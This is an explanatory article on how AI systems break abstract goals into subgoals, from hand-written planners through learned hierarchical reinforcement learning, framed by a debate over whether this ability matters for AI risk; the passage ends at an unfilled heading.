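# How well AI breaks abstract goals into subtasks, and why it matters for AI risk

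## What it means to break a goal into subtasks

Goal decomposition means breaking a broad goal into subgoals that an agent can carry out, and putting them in a workable order. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a program that operates a computer. A subgoal is an intermediate result that the agent pursues because it serves a larger goal. Psychologists have described human behaviour in terms of nested goals since the 1950s, and AI researchers have tried for about as long to give machines the ability to decompose goals. More recently, this ability has become part of the debate about AI risk, because several researchers think it is what useful tools still lack to become systems that could do large harm on their own.

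In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, explains the idea with a trip from his desk in New York to Paris. At the top level, his goal is to reduce his distance to Paris, and his two subgoals are to go to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport, he has to go down to the street and hail a taxi. To get to the street, he has to take the lift, which requires standing up, opening the office door and pressing a button. Standing up requires controlling his muscles millisecond by millisecond. These small muscle movements are the primitive actions, the smallest steps that the agent can take. For a program that works on a computer, the primitive actions would be key presses or calls to a software tool.

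Nobody plans the whole trip at the lowest level, millisecond by millisecond. A twelve-hour journey from door to door contains some 43 million milliseconds, and LeCun argues that such a plan would take too much computation. He also points out that a traveller at a desk doesn't know how long the taxi will take to arrive or how heavy the traffic will be. So the traveller makes a coarse plan, starts to act, and replans on the way. *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control* (2026) also opens with a trip to Paris, but it stresses how much people decide before they act, down to how they will work through a booking site. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since people book the flight in advance but work out the taxi as they go.

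LeCun said in the interview that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI", meaning in particular that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of description for itself. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he still held that current AI systems do not come close to planning as well as animals and humans. He has a stake in the dispute, since he chairs a company, AMI Labs, and devotes his research to an alternative to language models.

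### The terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the research on the problem belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to increase its reward. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, which is the information about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an action Aₜ, then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, written π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes that probability. The designer sets the rewards, and for the trip to Paris might give 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step.

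What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If Paris is 100 steps away, the return at the start is γ⁹⁹, which is about 0.37 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.00003 when γ is 0.9. An agent with the lower discount factor therefore has almost no incentive to leave the office.

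A sparse reward is one that arrives rarely, often only when the whole task is done. An agent trying to get to Paris scores zero on every attempt until it first gets there by chance, even if it reaches the airport gate. After a success, it still has to work out which of its many actions deserve the credit. This problem is called credit assignment. LeCun gives the example of board games, where a program gets no feedback on a sequence of moves until the game ends, and the learning method then has to use the outcome to evaluate the individual moves.

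Subgoals make it easier to work out which decisions led to an outcome. Suppose the traveller misses the flight because they left the office at five. Almost none of the millions of muscle movements they made beforehand were to blame. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a higher level chooses subgoals or skills and a lower level carries them out. It gives the example of a researcher looking back over an experiment, who will learn more by reviewing a few large decisions, such as how to prepare the data, than by reviewing every keystroke.

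People may compare results with their expectations at two levels at once, for a subgoal and for the larger goal. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 28 people lay in a brain scanner and chose between two casinos, then played two of the four slot machines inside to reach a target number of points. A player could do worse than expected on the last machine and still win the casino, so the experimenters could separate surprise about the machine from surprise about the casino. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists link with the value of states and actions, correlated with both. This is one small study that shows only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a subgoal gives a learner a result to learn from in addition to the final one.

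### Why subgoals shorten the search

Breaking a goal into subtasks helps an agent explore. If an agent has 4 possible actions at each step and only one sequence of 100 steps solves the task, trying whole sequences at random takes about 4¹⁰⁰ tries, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. At a billion tries a second, a computer would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years.

If ten recognisable subgoals lie along the route, 10 steps apart, with the goal itself as the last, the agent can search for the nearest subgoal and then search for the next one from there. Each search takes about 4¹⁰ tries, or 1,048,576. Ten searches take about 10.5 million tries, which the same computer finishes in a hundredth of a second. With b actions and k subgoals that lie n steps apart, the number of tries falls from bᵏⁿ to k × bⁿ, so it grows exponentially only with the gap between subgoals.

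The calculation assumes that somebody already knows all the right subgoals. Leaving out just one creates a 20-step gap and raises the total to about 1.1 trillion tries, roughly a hundred thousand times as many. The agent must also be able to tell when it has reached each subgoal. Otherwise it learns nothing until it gets all ten stretches right, which takes the search back to 4¹⁰⁰. The calculation further assumes that the agent can return to the last subgoal after a failed try, as a player can by reloading a saved game. Some real mistakes, such as missing the last flight, cannot be undone this way. The calculation also overstates how hard search without subgoals usually is, because most real tasks have many solutions and a learning agent does not search blindly.

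Still, the effect shows up in practice. *Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between* (2024) reports a pick-and-place problem in which other objects covered the target. A two-level planner that searched over two larger actions, grab and place, found a solution of 97 primitive actions in 73 seconds. A flat planner, which searched over the primitive actions directly, could not solve the problem in reasonable time. In a block-stacking task, the two-level planner needed 194 seconds for four blocks and 623 seconds for five, and the flat planner could solve neither in reasonable time. The two-level planner already had its larger actions when the search began, so these timings, like the arithmetic, show the benefit of good subtasks but don't include the work of finding them.

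Breaking a goal into subtasks can take more effort than it saves. Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent may need more experience and computation to discover a hierarchy of subtasks than to solve the task with a flat policy, which chooses primitive actions with no separate level for subgoals. The extra effort is worthwhile if the agent can reuse the pieces on many later tasks. A decomposition that suits the problem badly can slow learning or lock the agent into a mediocre solution. They give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from having to learn the motor control, but it isn't enough for a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. Subgoals can also mislead an agent that is rewarded for reaching them. A chess program that gets points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In 2013, Diuk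 and colleagues called the question of what makes a good decomposition "deep and open".

### Three jobs under one name

"Decomposition" covers proposing subgoals, checking that they are feasible and in the right order, and carrying them out while revising the plan. The arithmetic above assumes that the agent already has feasible, correctly ordered subgoals and a reliable signal of whether each stage succeeded.

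Proposing means coming up with intermediate results that would lead to the goal. For a trip to Paris, this mostly takes memory. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people learned most of the plans they use from others, and that a person who had never heard of aeroplanes would probably fail to work out the route. He granted that a language model trained on similar plans could also list the steps, down to the level where they can no longer be described in words. He did not expect it to plan for situations unlike any in its training.

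A list of steps for a trip may read well and still fail, because the passport has expired or the last flight leaves before any taxi could get there. The steps may also be right but in the wrong order, as when a traveller plans to go through security before buying a ticket. Checking a plan means finding such faults before acting on them, and it depends on who will carry out the plan. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu's notes on a Stanford course, describes the usual arrangement of two policies. The high-level policy takes the task and the current observation and outputs a subgoal, which the low-level policy turns into primitive actions. The subgoal has to be useful for the task and within the low-level policy's reach. The low-level policy can't reliably execute a subgoal that is too abstract, while one that is too detailed leaves the high-level policy doing nearly all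 of the original work.

Carrying out a plan includes tracking progress. Liu points out that an agent may stay stuck forever on a subgoal it wrongly judges unfinished, and that if it wrongly judges a subgoal finished, it will plan its next step from a state it never reached. Designers can avoid relying on these judgements by having the agent replan at fixed intervals. Long intervals delay recovery from a bad subgoal, while short ones use more computation and place more demands on the high-level policy.

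An agent that can revise after a failure can be much more likely to complete its plan. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing each subgoal, independently of the others, and cannot repair a failure. It then completes a plan of ten subgoals 35 per cent of the time and a plan of a hundred almost never. If it notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its chances rise to 90 per cent for ten subgoals and 37 per cent for a hundred, with the same plan and the same skill at each step.

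A system can do one of these jobs while people do the rest. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that robots use hierarchical planning, but that engineers typically design the hierarchy by hand and leave it fixed. Those engineers have done most of the proposing and checking. When a chatbot writes an itinerary, it does the proposing, and the tourist who follows it does the checking, for example by finding that a museum is closed. A claim that an AI system "can plan" or "cannot plan" therefore means little unless we know which jobs the system did and which a person did for it.

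### The claim about AI risk

Between 2019 and 2024, several researchers argued in different words that an AI system cannot pursue large harmful ends by itself unless it can break a broad goal into subgoals and complete them.

"By itself" excludes cases where a person supplies the plan and uses the system for parts of it. "Large" excludes harm that takes only a step or two, such as a single dangerous answer to a question. "Ability" needs the most care. It has to refer to what a system gets done, whatever its internal design, because the sentence would be false as a claim about components. Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions alone are always enough in principle to express the best policy, and Liu describes single policies that produce a plan and an action together, so a system with no separate planning component might still have the ability.

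People draw opposite conclusions from the claim that an AI system must be able to break goals into subtasks to run a long harmful project unaided. Those who think present systems lack this ability find the claim reassuring, while those who think the ability is arriving, or soon will, find it alarming. The reassuring inference is stronger, because if the claim is true and systems lack the ability, they can't run such a project unaided for as long as they lack it. The alarm needs further premises, since a system that could plan and execute a long project might still have no harmful aim, lack the access and resources to act on one, or work under supervision that would catch it. Both sides can accept the claim and disagree only about what AI systems can do, which experiments can test.

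## Hierarchies written by hand, 1974 to 2000

For most of the period from the 1970s to the end of the 1990s, programmers divided tasks into subgoals by hand, and programs selected the subgoals, fitted them together or learned to achieve them. Some of these programs were symbolic planners, which search over a logical description of the world before acting, and others were reinforcement learners.

### Symbolic planning

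A symbolic planner starts from a list of facts, such as "the box is in room 1", and a list of operators, which are actions with preconditions and effects. For example, "push the box through the door" requires the robot to be beside the box and the door to be open, and its effect is that the box is in room 2. The planner looks for a sequence of operators that leads from the current facts to the goal. STRIPS, which researchers at SRI built for a mobile robot around 1970, planned at a single level of detail.

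*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) described ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS that plans first with only the most important preconditions and then adds the others level by level. To move a box to the next room, such a planner can at first ignore whether the door is open and add the step of opening it later. Sacerdoti reported significant gains in problem-solving power on his examples.

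ABSTRIPS is a partial exception to the rule that people supplied the hierarchy. A person gave it a rough order of importance for the preconditions, and the program then classed a precondition as a detail if it could find a short plan to achieve it. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, a later reconstruction, calls it the first system to build such hierarchies automatically, but also found that the method assumes the details are independent of one another. A one-armed robot can easily open a door or hold a cup, but it can't do both at once. A planner that treats both as details discovers the conflict only after it has settled on a plan that needs them together. Where the assumption fails, ABSTRIPS can make the planner perform worse.

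*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* generalizes the earlier arithmetic about subgoals, showing that hierarchical planning can reduce an exponential search space to a linear one. The result depends on assumptions that the paper describes as difficult to guarantee in general, so it offers a heuristic for judging a proposed hierarchy.

Hierarchical task networks, which planners used from the mid-1970s, put more human knowledge into the program. The planner receives a task instead of a set of facts to bring about. For each task, a person writes one or more methods, and each method has a condition and an ordered list of subtasks. The planner replaces the task with the subtasks of a method whose condition holds, and repeats this until only primitive actions are left. These methods would be enough for a small version of the trip to Paris:

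| Task | Condition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Travel from A to a distant B | A flight connects them | Buy a plane ticket; get from A to the nearest airport; fly; get from the arrival airport to B |
| Get from X to Y | They are less than 2 km apart | Walk |
| Get from X to Y | The traveller has cash for the fare | Hail a taxi; ride; pay the driver |
| Get from X to Y | A railway connects them | Buy a train ticket; ride the train |

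Suppose the traveller is in a New York office with 100 dollars in cash and a bank card that works for plane and train tickets. The planner replaces "travel from the office to the hotel in Paris" with the four subtasks in the top row. Buying the plane ticket and flying are primitive actions. For "get from the office to the airport", walking fails because the airport is too far away, but the traveller can afford the 80-dollar taxi, so the planner inserts the three taxi actions. For "get from the arrival airport to the hotel", walking fails again and a taxi would cost 60 dollars when only 20 dollars in cash are left, so the planner uses the train. The finished plan has seven primitive actions: buy a plane ticket, hail a taxi, ride to the airport, pay the driver, fly, buy a train ticket and ride the train.

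The planner could check its plan and revise it. If the Paris trains were on strike, for example, it could go back and choose the train to the New York airport, saving the cash for a taxi in Paris. But it would never find the airport bus, because nobody had written a method for taking it.

### Managers and workers

Symbolic planners of this kind need someone to describe what each action does, but a reinforcement learner can find that out by acting. A common method is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return it will get if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

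In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton arranged Q-learners in a chain of command. They divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares, and gave each region a manager. Only the lowest level moves the agent. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region.

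Managers reward workers only for obeying. A worker that reaches the region its manager named gets its reward even if the goal is elsewhere, and a worker that stumbles on the goal while disobeying gets nothing. Dayan and Hinton call this reward hiding. It helps when reward is sparse, because the lower levels can become good at moving around the maze before the agent has ever found the goal. Under their other principle, information hiding, a worker doesn't know what order its manager received and a manager doesn't know how its worker carried out an order, so each level has fewer states to learn about.

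In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or pointless. Later it learned much faster, because a manager could send the agent straight to a distant region without making it explore everything on the way. The pattern was similar after the experimenters moved the goal. The system kept searching the old location for a while, but it had already learned how to get around the maze. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about the comparison because they made little effort to tune either learner.

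The theory is complicated by the fact that, as the workers improve, the same order starts to have different results, so a manager's environment keeps changing. In AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), Diogo Carvalho summarises a proof that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at every level. However, the way the maze is divided can limit what the system does. Dayan and Hinton found a square from which their trained agent went north when south would have been better, and they blamed the mistake on how they had divided the space. They also warned that a manager's coarse view may leave out information it needs, which can make a problem insoluble.

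### Programs with choices left open

*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1998) describes a method in which a programmer writes part of the policy and the agent learns the rest. The programmer's part consists of abstract machines, which are small programs with four kinds of state. An action state performs a primitive action, a call state starts another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step to be learned. A machine for going down a corridor might drive a robot forward until it meets an obstacle and then enter a choice state, so that the robot has to learn only whether to back away or follow the wall.

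The programmer decides how much to leave to the agent. A machine with no choice states is an ordinary program, while one that offers every primitive action at every step leaves the agent to learn an entire flat policy. Machines between these extremes rule out most of the behaviour that a flat learner would have to try, which may include the best behaviour if the programmer didn't think of it.

Options separate the reusable skill from the program that calls it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

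- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that the agent follows while the option runs.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

An option for docking a robot with its battery charger, for example, can start wherever the robot can see the charger. Its policy steers the robot towards the charger, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose skills and primitive actions in the same way.

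An agent that uses options no longer makes decisions at regular intervals. Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which each decision lasts one step and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In a semi-Markov decision process, decisions can last for different lengths of time. Sutton and colleagues show that adding a fixed set of options to a Markov decision process produces a semi-Markov one, if the agent runs each option to completion. Existing learning methods and convergence results for semi-Markov processes then apply.

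Suppose the agent starts option o in state s and the option stops k steps later in state s′. The agent updates its estimate by

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where r = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ is the discounted reward collected on the way, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The maximum is the value of the best option available in s′. The only difference from ordinary Q-learning is that k can be larger than 1.

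Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time, reaching the goal earns 1, every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9. Each room has two options, one for getting to each of its two hallways. Suppose the agent picks one of these options and reaches the hallway in 6 steps with no reward, so r = 0 and k = 6. Its estimate for the option was 0.2, and the best option from the hallway has an estimated value of 0.5. Based on this trip, the option's value is 0 + 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.266. With α = 1/8, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + (0.266 − 0.2)/8, or about 0.208.

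This one update carries information from the hallway back six steps. If every estimate inside the room had still been zero, one-step Q-learning on the same walk would have changed only the estimate for the last move into the hallway. The same effect speeds up planning when the agent already knows what its options do. With the goal in a hallway, planning with primitive actions spread accurate values outward one cell per round, while planning with the hallway options gave every state an accurate value within two rounds.

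These options suited that goal unusually well. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task, because every option ended in a hallway. Adding the primitive actions fixed this, and the planner closely approximated the right values everywhere by the fourth round. Sutton and colleagues also cite work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which extra options slowed planning.

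### Splitting the value of a subtask

Dietterich's MAXQ method, in the form he published in 2000, starts from a tree of tasks that a programmer writes. His standard example is a taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them. The root task has the subtasks "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger", and both use a further subtask, "navigate to a place". MAXQ divides the value of choosing subtask a inside parent task i into two parts:

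Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects to collect while subtask a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is the reward the agent expects to collect after a ends and until the parent task i finishes.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, a delivery adds 20 and there is no discounting. The taxi is 3 steps from the passenger, picking them up takes 1 step, the drive takes 6 and setting them down takes 1. The subtask "get the passenger" then has its own value of −4. Completing the root task afterwards is worth 20 − 7 = 13, so choosing "get the passenger" at the root is worth −4 + 13 = 9. The −4 splits in the same way, into −3 for navigating to the passenger and −1 for the pick-up that completes "get the passenger".

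The split lets the agent reuse what it learns. Driving to the station is the same task whether a passenger is waiting there or wants to go there, so the agent can learn it once. While driving to a passenger, it can also ignore the passenger's destination.

### Perfect parts and a poor whole

An agent can go the wrong way if it solves a subtask without regard to the rest of the task. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger outside the room it is in, and a programmer has written two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the charger". The west door is 2 steps from the robot and 20 steps from the charger. The east door is 5 steps from the robot and 6 steps from the charger. A robot that completes each subtask in the fewest steps leaves by the west door and takes 22 steps in total, when going through the east door would have taken 11.

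The 22-step route is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask has the best policy for its own objective, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The 11-step route is hierarchically optimal, because no policy that the hierarchy allows has a higher total return. MAXQ is designed for recursive optimality, and feudal learning also tends toward it because it rewards a worker only for its own task. Parr and Russell's machines learn their choices from the overall return and are designed for hierarchical optimality.

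An advantage of recursive optimality, however, is that the policy of leaving by the nearest door still works after somebody moves the charger, while the policy of going east may have to change. A programmer can give the robot a bonus for using the east door, but must first work out part of the solution.

Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be far from the best that the agent could do. In another experiment, Sutton and colleagues placed seven landmarks in an open space and gave the agent an option for travelling straight to each one. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, compared with 425 for the best route in primitive actions. Each option was optimal for reaching its own landmark, but the agent had to reach each landmark before it could turn. In a starker example, one option brings a moving weight to rest at position 1, and another brings it to rest at position 2.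 To get from 0 to 2, the agent has to stop halfway and accelerate again, and the trip takes more than 200 steps.

Their remedy is to let the agent interrupt an option. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the values are accurate, this never lowers the expected return, and raises it from any state where the agent has some chance of switching. Interruption cut the landmark route from 600 steps to 474 and the weight's trip to 121 steps, with almost no extra computation.

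Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show why interruption may recover only part of the loss. An agent that learned its choices on the assumption that it would finish every subtask may have learned the wrong choices for an agent that can switch. They separate the loss from finishing subtasks needlessly, which they call execution suboptimality, from the loss from having optimised for the wrong way of acting, which they call policy suboptimality. In a small grid where each step costs 1 point, they calculate the expected number of steps to the goal for each combination:

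| Upper-level policy | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent can switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for finishing each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Optimised for switching at every step | 14 | 8 |

Allowing an existing policy to switch saves one step, and optimising the policy for switching saves three more. The optimised policy is the worst of all when switching isn't allowed, because it makes choices that help only if the agent can switch later.

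Liu and Jing also trained agents in a four-room grid with random slips. With eight options and a slip probability of one-third, the average route fell from 28.9 steps to 23.4 when a trained agent could switch options partway through, and to 16.8 when its training had also taken switching into account. Agents that finished their options while gathering experience explored better and learned more effectively than agents that switched all the time from the start of training. Committing to an option therefore seems to help agents find out what works but hurt their performance afterwards, at least in small random mazes like these. The gains from switching were less consistent in other tasks. In a simulated running task with two options, switching raised the average score only from 2,257 to 2,269, with standard deviations above 500.

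Their guarantee that switching at every step is best holds for two-level hierarchies. Deeper hierarchies need an extra condition on which subtasks each level can call, and Liu and Jing give a counterexample where that condition fails and switching makes things worse. The analysis assumes a fixed hierarchy throughout, so it improves how a given set of subtasks is used but doesn't help find a better set.

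### People still chose the subgoals

In one experiment, Sutton and colleagues had the agent learn its hallway options. They assigned a value of 1 to the target hallway and 0 to the other ways out, then let the agent wander at random. Its estimates reliably approached the right values. The agent learned how to reach a hallway, but the experimenters had already chosen the hallways as subgoals. They wrote, "We assume the subgoals are given". Dayan and Hinton also acknowledged that their division of the maze into quarters was fairly arbitrary, and said that their method depends on a plausible hierarchy, preferably one that follows a natural division of the states.

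Symbolic planning had gone a little further. *Learning hierarchies of abstraction spaces* (1989) notes that earlier research had mostly used abstractions and had largely left unexplored how they form. It describes Alpine, a program that built more detailed hierarchies than ABSTRIPS did, with less prior knowledge. A person still had to formally define the operators and supply example problems, which is feasible for a puzzle but much harder for tasks in an office or on a street.

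In the reinforcement-learning systems, people proposed the subtasks and did much of the checking, and the agent learned to choose among the subtasks and carry them out. The most valuable human contribution was often very small. Someone who looks at the four-room grid sees at once that the hallways matter, while an agent that starts with only states and rewards has to discover this from experience. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides by Luo, explains that this is hard because the number of possible sets of options grows combinatorially, so a learner needs a great deal of experience or some further assumption about what a good option looks like. Later researchers, including those who built neural-network versions of feudal learning and options, tried many such assumptions.

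## Attempts to learn the subgoals, 2001 to 2026

From about 2001, researchers tried to build reinforcement learners that could find the hallways in the four-room grid on their own, and later the equivalent subgoals in video games and simulated robots.

### Doorways

Many of the first methods looked for bottlenecks, which are states that an agent must pass through to get from one part of its world to another. For example, two rooms of 25 squares each might be joined by one doorway. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of squares, 625 have one square in each room, so about half of all trips between two squares go through the doorway. No trip needs to visit a corner unless it starts or ends there. A program can therefore identify the doorway by counting visits to each location, without a built-in definition of a door.

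McGovern and Barto's 2001 method compared successful attempts with failed ones and looked for states that appeared only in the successes. Menache and colleagues (2002) treated the agent's experience as a network of states and cut it where the fewest links joined two large parts. With both methods, the agent then learned an option for reaching each bottleneck state it found.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) argues that these methods are hard to scale up because the search for subgoals is combinatorial, and that learning to reach the subgoals can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the whole task. Counting also works only if the agent meets the same state many times. That happens in a grid of 50 squares, but the exact screen of a video game may rarely repeat.

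### A key, a door and a list of objects

By the mid-2010s, neural networks could learn to play many Atari games from screen pixels, but they did badly when reward was sparse. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to collect a key worth 100 points, then take it to a door worth another 300. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that a standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, scored 0 on this game. The best earlier system it cites averaged 4.16 points.

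Their own system, h-DQN, uses two such networks. The upper one receives the screen and picks an object, such as the key or a ladder. The lower one receives the screen and the object's location, and chooses moves until the character touches the object or dies. The lower network is rewarded only for reaching the chosen object, and the upper network's reward is the game score. For about 2.3 million steps, Kulkarni and colleagues trained the lower network while the upper one picked objects at random. They then trained both for another 2 million steps, after which the agent scored about 400 points per episode (one attempt at the game), enough for reaching the key and the door.

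Kulkarni and colleagues still did much of the work of proposing subgoals themselves. They built a custom object detector to supply the candidates and decided in advance that achieving a subgoal would mean reaching an object. The agent learned which candidates to choose, in what order, and how to reach them. They listed automatic object discovery, a short-term memory, and the ability to interrupt a subgoal among the missing pieces for solving the whole game.

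In a much smaller test, the agent could treat every state as a possible subgoal. It started in the second of six states in a row, and the episode ended when it reached the first. The reward was 1 if the agent had visited the sixth state on the way and 0.01 otherwise. Each attempt to move right had a 50 per cent chance of moving it left instead. Ordinary Q-learning ended up earning 0.01, while the two-level learner averaged about 0.13. The best possible policy reaches the sixth state one time in five and averages about 0.21. Listing every state is practical with six states but not with a game screen.

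### Options learned from the task's reward

Bacon and colleagues' option-critic method replaces the separate search for subgoals with learning from the task's reward. The agent learns each option's policy, its stopping rule and how to choose among options, all together. The designer chooses only the number of options.

The agent learns when to stop through a gradual form of the interruption that Sutton and colleagues proposed in 1999. The advantage of the current option o in state s is

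A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return if the agent makes a fresh choice in s. If continuing is worth 0.6 and a fresh choice is worth 0.5, the advantage is +0.1, and the update makes the option less likely to stop there. If continuing is worth only 0.4, the advantage is −0.1 and the option becomes more likely to stop.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four-room grid, moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent learned the first task at about the same rate as two flat learners and recovered faster than they did after the goal moved. Whether the agent had four options or eight, they tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways mattered.

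This success did not carry over reliably to other tasks. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such methods often end up with options that stop after every step, or with one option that runs for the whole episode. In the first case the agent is back to choosing primitive actions, and in the second it has learned a flat policy. They also tried several versions of option-critic on simulated robots, and none gave reasonable results. They thought this was likely because options trained only on the task's reward had trouble learning to walk.

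The stopping rule helps explain why options shrink. If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimated value, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, o), so the current option's advantage is never positive. Updates can then make stopping more likely but never less likely. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason: an agent never needs options to get the best return, so options learned only for that purpose tend to disappear over time. Nothing prevents the opposite failure, in which one option takes over the task. All the options train on the same reward, and one that gets ahead early may be chosen more often and get more practice.

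*When Waiting is not an Option (2017)* proposes a deliberation cost, which works as a margin by which a new option must beat the current one. Suppose the current option is worth 0.50 and the best alternative is worth 0.52. Without a margin, the agent learns to switch for a gain of 0.02, but with a margin of 0.05 it learns to stay with the current option. The designer has to set the margin, and a large one can make the agent stay with a poor option.

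Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, also penalized the agent for switching options, but they gave each option its own reward. Their program learned these rewards by checking whether training the options on them improved the agent's results across many tasks. In another four-room grid, with practice goals in only three of the rooms, the agent found one option for getting to each of those rooms and a fourth that looked redundant. A new upper level then learned unseen goals faster with these options than with options from option-critic. However, the options depended on the practice tasks, and none led to the room without practice goals.

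### Asking for a direction or a position

FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory published in 2017, revived Dayan and Hinton's managers and workers, using neural networks for both. A network learns to represent each observation as a list of numbers. As The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains, the manager chooses a direction in which those numbers should change, and the worker learns actions that move the agent that way. The worker receives more reward the more closely the actual change matches that direction.

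When a system sets subgoals as directions in a set of numbers the network learns, nobody has to list the objects, but a direction may mean very little until those numbers are useful. Nachum, Lee and colleagues avoided this delay in their HIRO system. Its upper level sets subgoals as changes in the robot's own position readings, so the lower level can learn to reach them from the start of training.

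Their test robot was a simulated four-legged "ant". Every ten steps, the upper level outputs a goal gₜ, which is the change it wants from the present state sₜ. The lower level acts, the robot moves to sₜ₊₁, and the lower level receives the reward

rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

The double bars stand for distance, so the reward is minus the distance between the state requested and the state reached. Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) and the goal is (3, 4). If the robot then moves to (1, 0), it is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, away from the requested point, so its reward is about −4.5. The program then changes the goal to (2, 4), which is the same point measured from the robot's new position. In the experiments, the goals also covered the robot's height, torso orientation and limb positions.

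The two levels learn at the same time, which makes old experience misleading for the upper level. HIRO deals with this by relabelling past goals:

1. Early in training, the upper level requests a move of 5 metres east. The lower level can barely walk, and after ten steps the robot has stumbled 1 metre north. The program stores the request, the actions, the reward from the task and the state that the robot reached.
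2. Later, the lower level has learned to walk, and the same request really does take the robot 5 metres east.
3. The upper level keeps learning from stored experience, because collecting new experience is slow. The old record now teaches it that asking for 5 metres east leads 1 metre north, which is no longer true.
4. The program therefore looks for a goal that would make today's lower level repeat the recorded actions. It tries ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that the robot actually made, and eight random variations on that movement.
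5. For each candidate, it adds up the squared differences between the recorded actions and the actions that the lower level would choose now. It replaces the old goal with the candidate that has the smallest total.

Suppose the robot had one motor and the record contained the commands 0.2 and 0.4. If asked for 5 metres east, the current lower level would choose 0.9 and 0.8, which differ from the recorded commands by a total squared difference of 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. If asked for 1 metre north, it would choose 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.01. The program therefore changes the stored request to 1 metre north and leaves the actions, the reward and the resulting state unchanged. The record then roughly matches how the current lower level behaves, so the upper level can learn from it.

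Nachum, Lee and colleagues tested HIRO on three navigation tasks. In Ant Maze the robot walks round a U-shaped corridor, in Ant Push it has to move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. After up to 10 million steps of training, the best policies succeeded 99, 92 and 66 per cent of the time. A flat version made almost no progress. The team didn't test the original FeUdal Networks because the official code wasn't available. Instead, they put its main ideas into their own program, leaving out one component, and this imitation scored zero on all three tasks.

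Relabelling mattered most on the harder tasks. Without it, HIRO could still do quite well on some tasks, but the changing lower level became a clear problem in Ant Push and Ant Fall. In another version, the researchers trained the lower level for 2 million steps, froze it and then trained the upper level alone. This version did better on a simple apple-gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needed to keep learning new movements as it reached new places.

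### Subgoals out of reach

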